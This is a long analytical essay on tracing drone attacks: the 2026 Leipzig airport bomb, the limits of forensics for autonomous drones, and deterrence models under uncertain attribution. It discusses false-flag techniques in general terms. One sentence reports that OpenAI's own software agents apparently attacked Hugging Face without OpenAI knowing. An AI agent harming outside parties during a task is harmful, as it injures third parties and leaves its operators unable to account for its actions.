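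DNA inside the tin is strong evidence that he handled part of the bomb. The trace from the tree may be weaker evidence than it first seemed. The Ukrainian site Zaxid.net, relaying a later investigation by *The Telegraph* and *Welt am Sonntag*, reports that it was on a piece of glove near the antenna, and a glove can pass from one person to another. DNA also cannot show who paid him.

The other named suspect, Oleg L., was born in Russia and holds a Latvian passport. He flew to Berlin in late July, drove towards Leipzig in a hire car and left Germany two days before the attack, so he cannot have launched the drone on the spot. Investigators believe that he organised the attack. The Insider's *Suspect in Leipzig airport sabotage reportedly linked to Russian military intelligence* (2026) reports that German security agencies think he is an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service,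 and that they knew of his possible links to it when he arrived but did not put him under surveillance. It also describes a plan with three drones, two of which were wrecked on take-off.

The Insider and *Der Spiegel* have since described how an order might have reached Oleg L. According to their account, as summarised by UNIAN, a GRU colonel named Denis Smolyaninov was in touch with a Russian arms dealer, who contacted Oleg L. in July. Oleg L. then recruited the men who carried out the attack. They describe him as a small importer of tea, coffee and spices rather than an officer, useful to the GRU because his Latvian citizenship let him travel freely in the European Union.

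Such evidence weakens with each intermediary. If each of the three links between the colonel and Andrei K. is 90 per cent certain and the links are independent, the whole chain is about 73 per cent certain (0.9³). But the chain may be shorter. Fakti.bg's *Leipzig Airport Attack Explosives Were Transported to Germany via Bulgaria* (2026) reports that Oleg L. had known Smolyaninov for nearly 20 years. This makes it more plausible that the colonel gave Oleg L. instructions, but does not show that he did.

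Payments could strengthen such a case, because a transfer from an intelligence officer to a saboteur is hard to explain innocently. Intelligence services therefore pay in cash or cryptocurrency through several people. A hired saboteur may not know whom he is working for, or his recruiter may have lied about it, so even an honest confession can name the wrong government.

Investigators can fill some of the gaps by comparing the weapon with those from earlier attacks. In 2024 a man dug up a cache of drone parts and corn tins filled with explosives in a Lithuanian cemetery. Russian military intelligence had buried it, according to AP's *What to know as Germany investigates an explosive drone* (2026). The Leipzig bomb also used a tin, but that alone is weak evidence of a link, because tins are easy to get and the cache had been in the news. If Zaxid.net's account is right, both devices also contained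 metal plates with round hollows in them, which is stronger evidence because an imitator would be less likely to match that detail by chance.

The German newspaper *Bild* also reported that DNA from Leipzig matched a trace from the 2024 arson attack on the DHL logistics centre at the same airport, but it did not say whose DNA it was. Comparisons like these depend on the earlier attributions. If investigators wrongly blamed Russia for the cache or the fire, a close match would lead them to repeat the mistake.

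### What Germany published, and Russia's denial

American officials linked the Leipzig drone to the Russian government within three days, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Aviationist (2026). The German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, at first said only that he could not rule out "foreign powers", according to The Straits Times' *Top prosecutor leads drone probe in suspected attack on Germany’s national security*. On 1 September he and the foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said Russia was responsible.

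German ministers described the kinds of evidence they had but published very little of it. Wadephul said the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonation systems were familiar from other Russian operations and from the war in Ukraine (Burke and Ford, 2026, *Germany blames Russia for attempted airport drone attack*). Dobrindt cited findings from German and partner intelligence agencies (The Kyiv Independent, *Germany officially blames Russia for drone attack attempt at Leipzig airport*). He called the attackers "low-level agents" acting for Russian state authorities but would not explain how investigators knew this. The written version of Wadephul's *Statement by Foreign Minister Wadephul at a joint press conference* (2026) lists the measures against Russia, such as closing its consulate in Bonn, but contains no evidence.

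Russia's embassy called the incident a Ukrainian provocation, and Putin told reporters that the proof "has been planted". He also accused Germany's leaders of using Russia to distract voters. He could point to a state election five days away, in which a party that wants closer ties with Moscow was leading the polls, according to Internazionale's *Germany says Russia responsible for drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026). But Germany would also have had a reason to announce a true finding before the election, so the timing is poor evidence either way.

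Independent experts took the possibility of a false flag seriously at first. In bluewin's *Drone Carrying Explosives at Leipzig/Halle Airport*, Matthias Uhl, a specialist on the Russian military, cited German officials' reluctance to blame Moscow as one reason to do so. That reluctance ended on 1 September. To frame Russia, somebody would have had to recruit these particular men, or plant one man's DNA inside a tin and arrange for the other's journey to fit the attack. A capable intelligence service might manage this, but Russian direction is the simpler explanation and very probably the right one. The published evidence is much stronger on who prepared the bomb than on who ordered it. A court may never test any of it, because investigators doubt that the suspects will return to Europe.

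### Judging from a pattern

For most suspicious drones over Europe, investigators have no physical evidence such as wreckage or DNA. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, examined 144 incidents in a July 2026 report and judged a Kremlin campaign "highly likely". It based this judgement on patterns across the incidents and had no recovered drones to examine.

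An analyst who sees a pattern of incidents asks how much more probable the pattern would be with a campaign behind it than without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst starts by putting the chance of a Russian campaign at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Five drones then appear over military bases, and each appearance is twice as probable with a campaign as without one. If the appearances are independent, the odds are multiplied by 2⁵, or 32, and rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. But suppose that one real or imagined drone got into the news, and the other four reports came from guards who were watching the sky because of it. The five reports then provide little more evidence than one, and the odds rise only to about 1 to 2, a probability of about 33 per cent.

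In British government intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of about 80 to 90 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent and "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent. Other institutions may use the same words more loosely. Analysts also distinguish probability from confidence, which depends on how good their information is. They can judge a Russian campaign highly likely but have low confidence in that judgement if the pattern points clearly to Russia but the reports behind it are poor. A judgement that a campaign is highly likely also does not mean that each of the 144 incidents was probably Russian, because a real campaign could account for only a few dozen of them.

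Critics of such collections object that some sightings were not of drones. In late 2025 the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the website Dronewatch reviewed about 60 European incidents and found no public evidence of a drone in most of them. People had mistaken aircraft and even stars for drones. During a similar scare in New Jersey in 2024, the FBI received about 5,000 tips and judged that only about 100 deserved further investigation. Guards at airports and bases are the people most likely to be looking for drones, so mistaken sightings cluster around those sites and can produce much the same map as a spying campaign.

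The German police have been more cautious than the IISS about attributing individual drones to Russia. They registered more than 1,000 suspicious drone flights in 2025. Holger Münch, who heads the federal criminal police, suspected a state but said that nobody could assume with "100% certainty" that Russia was guiding all of the drones, according to DW's *Germany registers over 1,000 suspicious drone flights* (2025). The Leipzig attack, which came after the IISS report, makes a Russian campaign more plausible. But it is weak evidence that Russia was behind the older sightings, because a bomb aimed at one aircraft is a different kind of operation from unexplained lights over a base.

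### Weeks of work and hours of pressure

| Attack | First public accusation or claim | Government judgement | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abqaiq, 2019 | Same day: the Houthis claim it, the United States blames Iran | 9 days: three European governments blame Iran | About 4 months: UN experts rule out a Houthi launch |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Within hours: press reports blame Russia | Within a day: probably a Ukrainian missile | About 10 months: experts reportedly confirm this |
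| Leipzig/Halle, 2026 | 3 days: leaked American intelligence points to Russia | 28 days: Germany blames Russia | 3 months: police still seek a third person |

Investigators reached their quickest reliable judgement at Przewodów, where allied forces were already watching the sky because of the Russian attack. The missile had flown high enough to track, and nobody had tried to disguise it. At Leipzig the attackers had hidden their involvement, and the police had to wait for results from laboratories and foreign databases. Attribution can take far longer, as when the Czech government blamed the GRU in 2021 for explosions at an ammunition depot in 2014.

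The pressure to respond starts within hours. At Przewodów the first widely reported account was wrong, and for one evening NATO governments faced calls to respond to a Russian attack on Poland that had not happened. The Polish government convened its security council, put some forces on higher alert and waited for the evidence. Germany could take four weeks over the Leipzig bomb because it had harmed nobody. The aircraft was carrying about 25,000 litres of fuel, according to Zaxid.net. If it had burned, Germans would have demanded an answer much sooner, and the fire might have destroyed the tin with the DNA in it. A successful attack can therefore leave a government with less time and less evidence than a failed one.

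Governments also hold back much of what they find. Publishing an intercept warns the other side to change its codes or look for an informer, and publishing a radar track reveals what the radar can detect. Agencies that receive a secret from an ally usually need that ally's permission to release it. Police withhold details that only the bomb-maker could know so that they can test a confession. Voters also expect a government to act once it has named a culprit, so a government that is not ready to act may prefer to wait before naming one.

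Germany seems to have compromised by showing its allies more than it showed the public. NATO's secretary general said Berlin had presented clear evidence, according to TWZ. Sharing evidence privately helps with sanctions and joint statements, but outsiders cannot tell whether a government is withholding evidence or has none.

Secrecy also affects which questions the public can settle. A government that displays a wreck, as Saudi Arabia did with missile parts in 2019, gives away little, because the state that built the weapon already knows how it works. Evidence about who gave the order tends to come from intercepts and informers, which governments have the strongest reasons to protect. A well-informed member of the public can therefore often work out who made a weapon, but usually has to take a government's word for who ordered its use.

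## What makes an autonomous weapon harder to trace?

Many of the problems investigators have in tracing autonomous drones arise because the drones are cheap, not because they are autonomous. Autonomy mainly removes evidence about the operator, such as a radio signal or a video feed. It also adds evidence, because an autonomous drone has to carry instructions that a pilot would remember.

### What is already hard with cheap drones

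Cheap drones use mostly commercial parts, and the same model of Chinese motor may end up in a Russian drone, a Ukrainian one or a farmer's crop sprayer. *Drone Forensics*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, warns that 3D printing and a global supply of parts will help people build one-off or heavily modified drones, which are hard for investigators to analyse.

Recognizing a drone's design may not help investigators much either. Another state may have copied the design, as the United States did with the Shahed, or it may have captured the drone or received it from an ally. *Rogues with Robots* (Moreland, 2025) reports that Iran gives drones to Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, so investigators who correctly identify an Iranian drone still don't know whether Tehran or one of these groups decided to launch it.

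In August 2018, two drones carrying explosives failed to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He blamed Colombia. Moreland recounts that others blamed dissidents in Venezuela, Colombia and the United States, or suspected that Maduro's own government had staged the attack. The drones used satellite navigation, but nobody has suggested that they chose their own target.

An attacker can also launch cheap drones from almost anywhere without making them autonomous. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in several time zones with roughly 100 small drones that it had smuggled nearby in wooden containers. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, according to *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. Ukraine claimed the attack at once. If it had kept quiet, the Russians would have had to start tracing the attack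 from the containers and whoever had delivered them.

### No radio link and no pilot nearby

A pilot normally exchanges radio signals with a drone until it hits. Defenders may be able to intercept the video or locate the transmitter, and a captured radio may contain settings that match those used in other attacks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, the approximately six drones that flew towards the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia emitted no radio signals.

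A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no radio link, and neither did the German V-1 flying bombs of 1944. Expensive anti-ship missiles can find a moving ship by themselves, but so few states own them that using one narrows the list of suspects. Autonomy lets an attacker find and attack moving ships, lorries or people without a radio link, using a drone that almost anybody could have built.

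An autonomous drone at Leipzig would have left the police without the DNA found near the antenna, but they would still have had the stronger evidence from the tin of explosives.

Autonomy can also give the people who launch a drone more time to escape. Suppose that police close the roads half an hour after a strike and that the suspects drive at 80 km an hour. A pilot who had to stay near the launch site until the strike could be up to 40 km away, which gives police an area of about 5,000 square kilometres to search. Someone who set a timer and left six hours before the strike could be up to 520 km away, and the search area would be about 850,000 square kilometres, more than twice the size of Germany.

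Pilots can get a similar head start by controlling the drone over a mobile-phone network, as the Ukrainians reportedly did in June 2025. The phone company may then have records of the connection, whereas a timer leaves no such records. Leaving early also doesn't erase evidence that someone was there. Investigators identified the suspected organiser of the Leipzig attack even though he had left Germany before it.

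### Was the target ordered or chosen in error?

Video from a piloted drone can be evidence of intent. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 Russian drone strikes in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects deliberately. In eight cases it matched witnesses' accounts with videos posted on Telegram channels linked to the Russian military. The operators were watching the same footage during the strikes, so they knew what they were hitting.

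An autonomous drone may record pictures of what it hits, but if nobody was watching them, they do not show that anybody decided to hit it. Suppose such a drone crosses a border and destroys a bus. Its owner may have ordered an attack on that bus or on any large vehicle, the software may have mistaken the bus for a rocket launcher, or an enemy may have misdirected the drone. Investigators might be able to tell which of these happened if the drone's computer survives and they can read it.

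| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The owner ordered an attack on this bus | Its position or picture in the mission file |
| The owner ordered attacks on any large vehicle | A target list that includes buses |
| The software made a mistake | The same wrong label when investigators run the stored images through the software again |
| An enemy misdirected the drone | Recorded positions that do not match the ground in the images |

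Investigators can rerun the software only if the program and the images both survive the explosion, which tends to destroy them. Even if the software repeated its mistake, it would be hard to tell whether the owner had sent the drone to a bus station knowing that the software confused buses with rocket launchers.

A government can exploit this uncertainty. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) predicted that even if investigators traced such a weapon, the responsible government could easily excuse the strike as an unavoidable malfunction. Governments can give the same excuse for weapons without AI, and it may be true, as India's explanation of the BrahMos launch apparently was. But recognition software can make a terrible mistake while every component works normally, so investigators may not find the kind of broken part that a mechanical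 fault can leave.

Lawyers treat an unidentified attacker and an absence of intent as separate problems. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, points out that the person behind a cyberattack is often hard to identify, and that with an autonomous weapon there may be no one who had the guilty mind that a war crime requires. An autonomous cyberattack combines both problems. Where no individual can be held criminally responsible, Jain thinks it is better to rely on the responsibility of the warring party that used the weapon, but that still requires knowing which party used it.

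An owner may not know either. People who launch a drone that is designed to lose contact may never learn what it hit, so they may sincerely deny responsibility for their own attack. Software agents can cause the same confusion. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on 16 July 2026, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned this only when it contacted Hugging Face.

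### Evidence from the drone's computer

A recognition model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust in training until the software gives the right answers. Many good models are free to download. If investigators find an unaltered copy of one in a wreck, they learn very little about who used it, because anyone could have downloaded it.

It is unclear how often drone makers rely on public software. A *New York Times* report reprinted by NZ Herald found that many Ukrainian weapons used code found online and hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi. A later *New York Times* article in the AI Incident Database describes drones whose proprietary software was trained on large data sets but often runs on the same hobbyist computers. Both accounts are probably right, since a developer can download a public model and retrain it on private images.

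Retraining changes a model's weights, so if two wrecks contain identical retrained weights that nobody has published, the drones very probably share a source. The list of objects that the model can recognise may also help identify the attacker, because a state is unlikely to train a drone to find a type of launcher that only its own army uses. A drone that navigates by camera must carry pictures of the ground it will cross. New buildings or craters in those pictures could date them, and the angle and sharpness might show whether a satellite or another drone took them.

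The hardware gives investigators other clues. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainians have linked the computer module from Zaporizhzhia to four families of Russian weapons. The module is therefore more typical of Russian weapons than you would expect from its price, but plenty of students and robotics companies use it too. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that the circuit board carrying the module was stamped "Made in China" and that nobody has established how the Russian military obtained it.

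A manufacturing date can be more useful than a design for tracing a weapon. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the same type of module in a Russian S-71M cruise missile was made in March 2025. Unless somebody later replaced the module, the missile could not have been finished before then, and the date would disprove any Russian claim that Ukraine had captured it in 2024.

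Attackers can also plant false clues in software. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that AI could write programs in the style of a known hacking group, and that attackers who use the same AI tools would be harder to tell apart. Hackers have already forged such clues without AI. In February 2018, they disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program whose file header imitated one used by a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery because the header did not match the rest of the program, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

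A header is easier to check than a set of weights, because programmers know what it should contain. No one can tell who trained a set of weights by looking at the millions of numbers in it. A copied file is also identical to the original, whereas a copied airframe usually differs in its glue or metal. Because the module from Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, Ukraine could now install the module's software in a captured drone. There is no sign that Ukraine has done so, but a third country investigating a later strike would have to consider that possibility.

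### How much a match proves

Suppose investigators suspect two states of a drone strike. Before they examine the wreck, motive and opportunity suggest a 70 per cent chance that the first did it and a 30 per cent chance that the second did, or odds of 7 to 3. The wreck then turns out to match the first state's design.

If only the first state can use that design, the match is strong evidence against it. Investigators sometimes misidentify wrecks, so suppose the match is 50 times more likely if the first state is guilty than if the second is. The odds become 7 × 50 to 3, or 350 to 3, and the probability that the first state is guilty rises to 350/353, or about 99 per cent.

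Now suppose that the second state has copies of the drone and would use them to frame the first. The match is then about equally likely whichever state is guilty, so investigators learn almost nothing about who used the weapon by correctly identifying it. The odds stay at 7 to 3, and the probability stays near 70 per cent.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose the wreck would certainly match if the first state were guilty, and would match with probability *q* if the second were. The probability that the first state is guilty is then 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3*q*).

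| Chance of a match if the second state is guilty (*q*) | Probability that the first state is guilty |
|---|---|
| 2% | 99% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 100% | 70% |

The second state's copies matter little if it would rarely use them. An investigator therefore has to estimate how willing a suspect is to frame somebody, which is much harder than identifying a circuit board. An accused government also has a strong incentive to exaggerate that willingness.

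A match between the weapon and a state's known drone can even be evidence that the state is innocent. Suppose that the first state, if guilty, would use its own recognisable drone only half the time because it would prefer to stay hidden, while the second, if guilty, would use a copy of that drone nine times out of ten. The match then lowers the probability that the first state is guilty from 70 per cent to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.27), or about 56 per cent.

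The same calculation applies to piloted drones, but software makes copying easier, since anyone with a readable file can duplicate it in seconds. Investigators can avoid the problem by using evidence that the second state could not copy, such as a payment or a radar track. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* similarly argues that AI may remove some technical clues to who carried out a hack but leave the attackers' motives and perhaps a money trail.

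### Can forensics prove that a drone acted autonomously?

Knowing whether a person chose the target is often important for judging intent or checking whether a state has broken a rule against autonomous weapons. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, an analysis for the website Lawfare, Kallenborn (2025) asks whether investigators can find this out after a strike. He argues that inspecting factories would not help much, because autonomy may be just a software setting.

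Kallenborn's strongest test is whether the drone had any means of receiving commands. If it had none, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. A chip designed for AI is weaker evidence, because drones with a human in the loop also use such chips for steering and image processing. But he considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous.

Both tests need qualifications. A drone without a receiver may have flown to coordinates that a person entered, so investigators also need to find a camera and software that could choose a target. The second test is probably too strict. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, homes in on radars that no person has picked for it, and it does not need an AI chip to do so. A small recognition program can also run on an ordinary processor, though slowly.

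Ukrainian investigators had better evidence in Zaporizhzhia. The missing antenna, the camera, the stored images of the terrain and the recognition code together make a convincing case that the software made the final choice. However, outsiders have had to trust Ukraine about the drone that killed three people. Meduza notes that *New York Times* reporters photographed the modules from two other drones, and that the newspaper did not show the wreck of the fatal one.

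Drones that can attack either autonomously or under an operator's control are harder to judge. In March 2021, United Nations experts reported that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence procurement agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. An operator can also control a Kargu-2, so a wreck with a receiver and a capable computer would fit both accounts. Investigators would need a log of which mode was on to tell which account was true.

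A drone's behaviour in flight can also help show whether it is autonomous, according to Kallenborn. A drone that reacts faster than any human could is probably acting on its own, and a few hundred drones that adapt together to unexpected events are unlikely to have individual pilots. But a drone with last-mile guidance also reacts faster than a human, even though a person picked its target. The number of drones alone can also be misleading, since Ukraine reportedly had a pilot for each of about 100 drones in June 2025.

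Kallenborn acknowledges that forensics may fail, since military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators have fewer reference copies of military drone software than of commercial drone software. He suggests combining evidence from the wreck with intercepted orders and knowledge of the army's training and doctrine. He also calls for more research on methods designed to detect autonomy. Even a perfect method would show how the drone chose its target but not who launched it.

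### Are autonomous attacks attributed less often?

Gerald Mako argues in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that these weapons may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which would make violations harder to verify and easier to deny. This is plausible for the Ukrainian "Terminator" drones, which reportedly attacked near Bakhmut without a communications link. But operators' logs usually stay with the attacker, so a foreign investigator would rarely have seen them. The loss of evidence mainly affects defenders who would have intercepted the signal and commanders trying to learn what their own weapons did.

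Armies may also be collecting more evidence than before. In *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, Wells (2025) describes the information and material that military forces gather as valuable but under-examined evidence of war crimes. Cameras along the front could record an autonomous drone's approach even if the drone transmitted nothing, but the recordings would help others trace it only if the army that held them was willing to share them.

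No one has shown that investigators identify the users of autonomous weapons less often than the users of piloted ones. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a way to score states' responsibility for cyberattacks, but says the method would need a set of attacks whose perpetrators are known and data comparing attacks by AI with attacks by people. Researchers would need similar data for drones.

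They would also need many cases. If investigators correctly attributed 80 per cent of piloted attacks and 60 per cent of autonomous ones, a study would need about 80 attacks of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual statistical standard. The public record contains only a handful of well-documented autonomous strikes, and nearly all took place between armies already at war, where hardly anybody doubted who had launched the drones.

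## How sure must a state be before it strikes back?

Investigators can often show that a state is probably behind an attack, but they can seldom be certain. The victim then has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to strike back, which depends on what it would gain by punishing the right state and what it would lose by striking the wrong one. International law sets separate conditions, some of them stricter.

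### The threshold

Let *B* be what the victim gains by retaliating against the state that attacked it, compared with doing nothing. Let *C* be what it loses by striking an innocent state. If the probability that the suspect is guilty is *p*, retaliation is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

If *C* is four times *B*, the threshold is 80 per cent. A government that is 70 per cent sure should wait, because with *B* set to 1, the expected value of striking back is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5.

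| Cost of striking an innocent state, compared with the benefit of punishing a guilty one | Certainty needed |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 19 times as large | 95% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

How sure a state must be depends on how it plans to respond. A government that wrongly expels diplomats can apologise and let them return, but it cannot undo a missile strike. If it is 70 per cent sure who attacked it, it may be right to expel the diplomats but wrong to fire the missile.

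The threshold can also fall during a crisis. If the victim expects a second attack that retaliation would prevent, *B* rises, and once *B* equals *C* the victim needs to be only 50 per cent sure. This may be rational, but a government will then accept weaker evidence when it has had the least time to check it.

An attacker can escape retaliation even when the victim thinks it is probably guilty. If the victim must be 80 per cent sure before striking back, and the attacker keeps it only 75 per cent sure, the attacker goes unpunished. The attacker can do this more than once, although the victim's doubts should shrink. If two attacks are independent and each is 75 per cent likely to be the suspect's work, there is a 94 per cent chance that the suspect carried out at least one. But the attacks may not be independent, since anyone who framed the suspect for the first probably framed it for the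 second.

A third party that wants to provoke a catalytic war must instead push the victim over the threshold. Weak evidence may be enough. If the victim is already 70 per cent sure who attacked it, a planted clue that seems twice as likely to appear if the suspect is guilty as if it is innocent raises the odds of guilt from 7:3 to 14:3, or 82 per cent. A victim that allows for planted clues is harder to trick, but it will also give less weight to genuine ones.

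### How one aggressive state shelters others

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this decision as a game between one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets a chance to attack. The defender then sees evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It may see an attack when there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong state. The defender gains *y* by striking the guilty state and loses 1 − *y* by striking an innocent one, so it retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. This is the same threshold, with *B* = *y* and *C* = 1 − *y*.

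The main result is that attackers affect one another even if they never communicate. Suppose two attackers, Red and Blue, attack equally often, and the defender's evidence points to the right one 80 per cent of the time. The defender retaliates if it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. When the evidence points to Blue, the defender is 80 per cent sure that Blue is guilty, so it retaliates. If Red then starts attacking twice as often, more of the evidence that points to Blue comes from Red's attacks, and the probability that Blue is guilty falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. The defender no longer retaliates against Blue, so Blue has a reason to attack more.

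This process has a limit because suspicion depends on how often each attacks compared with the other. If both double their attacks, evidence against Blue is as convincing as it was at the start. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game has only one equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. They also conclude that a defender should not concentrate on its one or two worst enemies, because others can attack and let suspicion fall on those enemies.

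Investigators can wrongly blame an obvious suspect. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate another. The best state to imitate is one that is aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect, identify and copy. Iran fits this description well, and the United States has copied its Shahed-136 drone, but that is not evidence that anyone has framed Iran.

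### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

Better detection does not always discourage attacks. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks and detects the rest through two kinds of evidence. One kind usually indicates Israel, and the other appears only after a Saudi attack. Either kind makes Iran sure enough to retaliate, which deters some attacks by both countries.

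Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected attacks produce the second kind of evidence. That evidence used to prove Saudi guilt but now makes it only 38 per cent likely, so Iran stops retaliating when it sees that evidence. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks whenever it can. Some of its attacks produce the first kind of evidence, which makes Iran less sure of Israel's guilt too, so Iran stops retaliating altogether.

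| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 1 in 3 | None |
| Certainty that Israel is guilty, on the first kind of evidence | 76% | 67% |
| Certainty that Saudi Arabia is guilty, on the second kind | 100% | 50% |
| Israel attacks when it has the chance | 80% | 100% |
| Saudi Arabia attacks when it has the chance | 50% | 100% |

Even a clue that never misleads can make attacks more likely. Suppose investigators learn to recognise a hidden mark that only one rival's drones carry, but the mark survives in just a third of the wrecks. Finding it makes them certain the rival is guilty, but not finding it leaves them less sure than before, because a guilty rival's drone might have shown it. The rival can therefore escape punishment more often when the mark burns up. In a version of this example about computer code, Baliga and colleagues calculate that the attacker would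 attack in a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

These are special cases. In the model, deterrence always improves if the defender reduces false alarms, or detects more attacks without making the attackers harder to identify. A radar that can tell a drone from a star is therefore a safe investment. A microphone that picks up more drones but doesn't help identify who sent them could be a poor investment if those drones are unusually hard to trace.

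The defender can also do better by committing in advance, for example in a published doctrine, to retaliate more readily than it would otherwise want to, but only when the evidence is strong. In one example, a defender that makes no commitment retaliates half the time on both weak and strong evidence, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. If the defender does commit, it retaliates three times in four on strong evidence and never on weak evidence, and the attacker takes only a quarter of its opportunities. This is a good argument against programming machines to return fire across a border, because the evidence in the first few seconds is usually weak.

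### When to let an attack pass

Some victims know who attacked them and still keep quiet. After Israel bombed an unfinished nuclear site in Syria, for example, the Syrian government at first would not admit there had been an attack. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains such silence with a game in which the victim must judge whether blame would hurt the attacker. "Blame" can mean a public accusation or a counterattack.

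If the attacker is vulnerable, the victim gains *g* by blaming it. If the attacker is not, the victim loses *C*, perhaps because it looks powerless or suffers a second attack. If the victim says nothing, it loses *n*, for instance through public anger. Let *v* be the victim's estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. The victim does better to blame the attacker than to stay silent if *v* is greater than (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*). With *C* at 4, *g* at 1 and *n* at 0, the threshold is again 80 per cent, but it applies to the chance that blame will work, not the chance that the suspect is guilty. If *n* is 1.5, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. If *n* is 4, the victim should accuse the attacker however small the chance that this will hurt the attacker.

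A victim that knows for certain that blame would not hurt the attacker should tolerate the attack, unless staying silent would hurt the victim more than making a futile accusation. In this game, such an attacker always attacks, however good the victim's forensics are. An attacker that is vulnerable to blame may hold back even if the victim is unsure. If it would lose four times as much from being blamed as it would gain from attacking, a 25 per cent chance that the victim knows enough to blame it is about enough to deter it. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, and does better to reduce what the attacker gains or increase what the attacker stands to lose.

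That conclusion is too strong for drones. The game has only one possible attacker, so it leaves out the main danger when several countries use similar weapons, which is that the victim punishes an innocent state. Baliga and colleagues include that danger but assume that retaliation always hurts its target. For a small country attacked by a nuclear power, the question in Edwards and colleagues' game may matter more, since knowing for certain who attacked would not give it a safe way to respond.

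### From cyberattacks to drones

Both papers are mainly about cyberattacks, but the same arithmetic applies to physical attacks. Baliga and colleagues also mention conventional conflict, citing the Russian soldiers without insignia in Ukraine in 2014. The values are probably different for physical attacks. An explosion is harder to miss than a hack, and a drone's range rules out most countries as the attacker. Governments will also find it harder to ignore deaths that people have filmed on their phones, so *n* is higher and victims may accuse somebody on weaker evidence.

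A more serious problem is that both games include only deliberate attacks. An autonomous weapon may strike a neighbour by mistake, and retaliation cannot deter a mistake, though it might make the owner more careful. For a victim that wants to punish only deliberate attacks, a malfunction is rather like a false alarm. If nine in ten drone strikes across a border are deliberate, a victim that needs to be 80 per cent sure a strike was deliberate will retaliate when it has no other information. It will not retaliate if malfunctions become so common that only half the strikes are deliberate. Unreliable weapons can therefore make deliberate attacks safer for the attacker, even if the weapons belong to someone else.

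### Accidents as cover

Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, accused Russia of planning to use this kind of doubt. On 17 September 2026 he told parliament that Russia intended to launch drones and missiles at countries supporting Ukraine and pass the strikes off as accidents, according to Cyprus Mail's *Poland's Tusk says Russia plans 'hybrid' missile and drone attacks* (2026). He said the aim was to paralyse NATO or weaken its members' resolve to respond together. ETV Bharat's *Poland Warns Russia Is Planning Drone Or Rocket Strikes On NATO Territory* (2026) quotes his prediction that "the official narration will be that it's an accident", and he said NATO would then seem to have no reason to respond.

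In the week before Tusk spoke, a Russian drone hit a passenger train in Ukraine about 2 km from the Polish border, and NATO jets shot down a drone in Lithuania. KNBA's *Poland's prime minister warns of Russian 'accidental' attacks on Ukraine's allies* (2026) also reports that the Polish military had recovered a Russian drone off the country's north-western coast, reportedly with a warhead. Tusk said that nothing suggested an invasion. Russia's foreign ministry has dismissed European accusations of hybrid attacks as contrived and far-fetched. Tusk cited intelligence without publishing it and was appealing to allies for support, so his speech is better evidence of Poland's fears than of Russia's plans.

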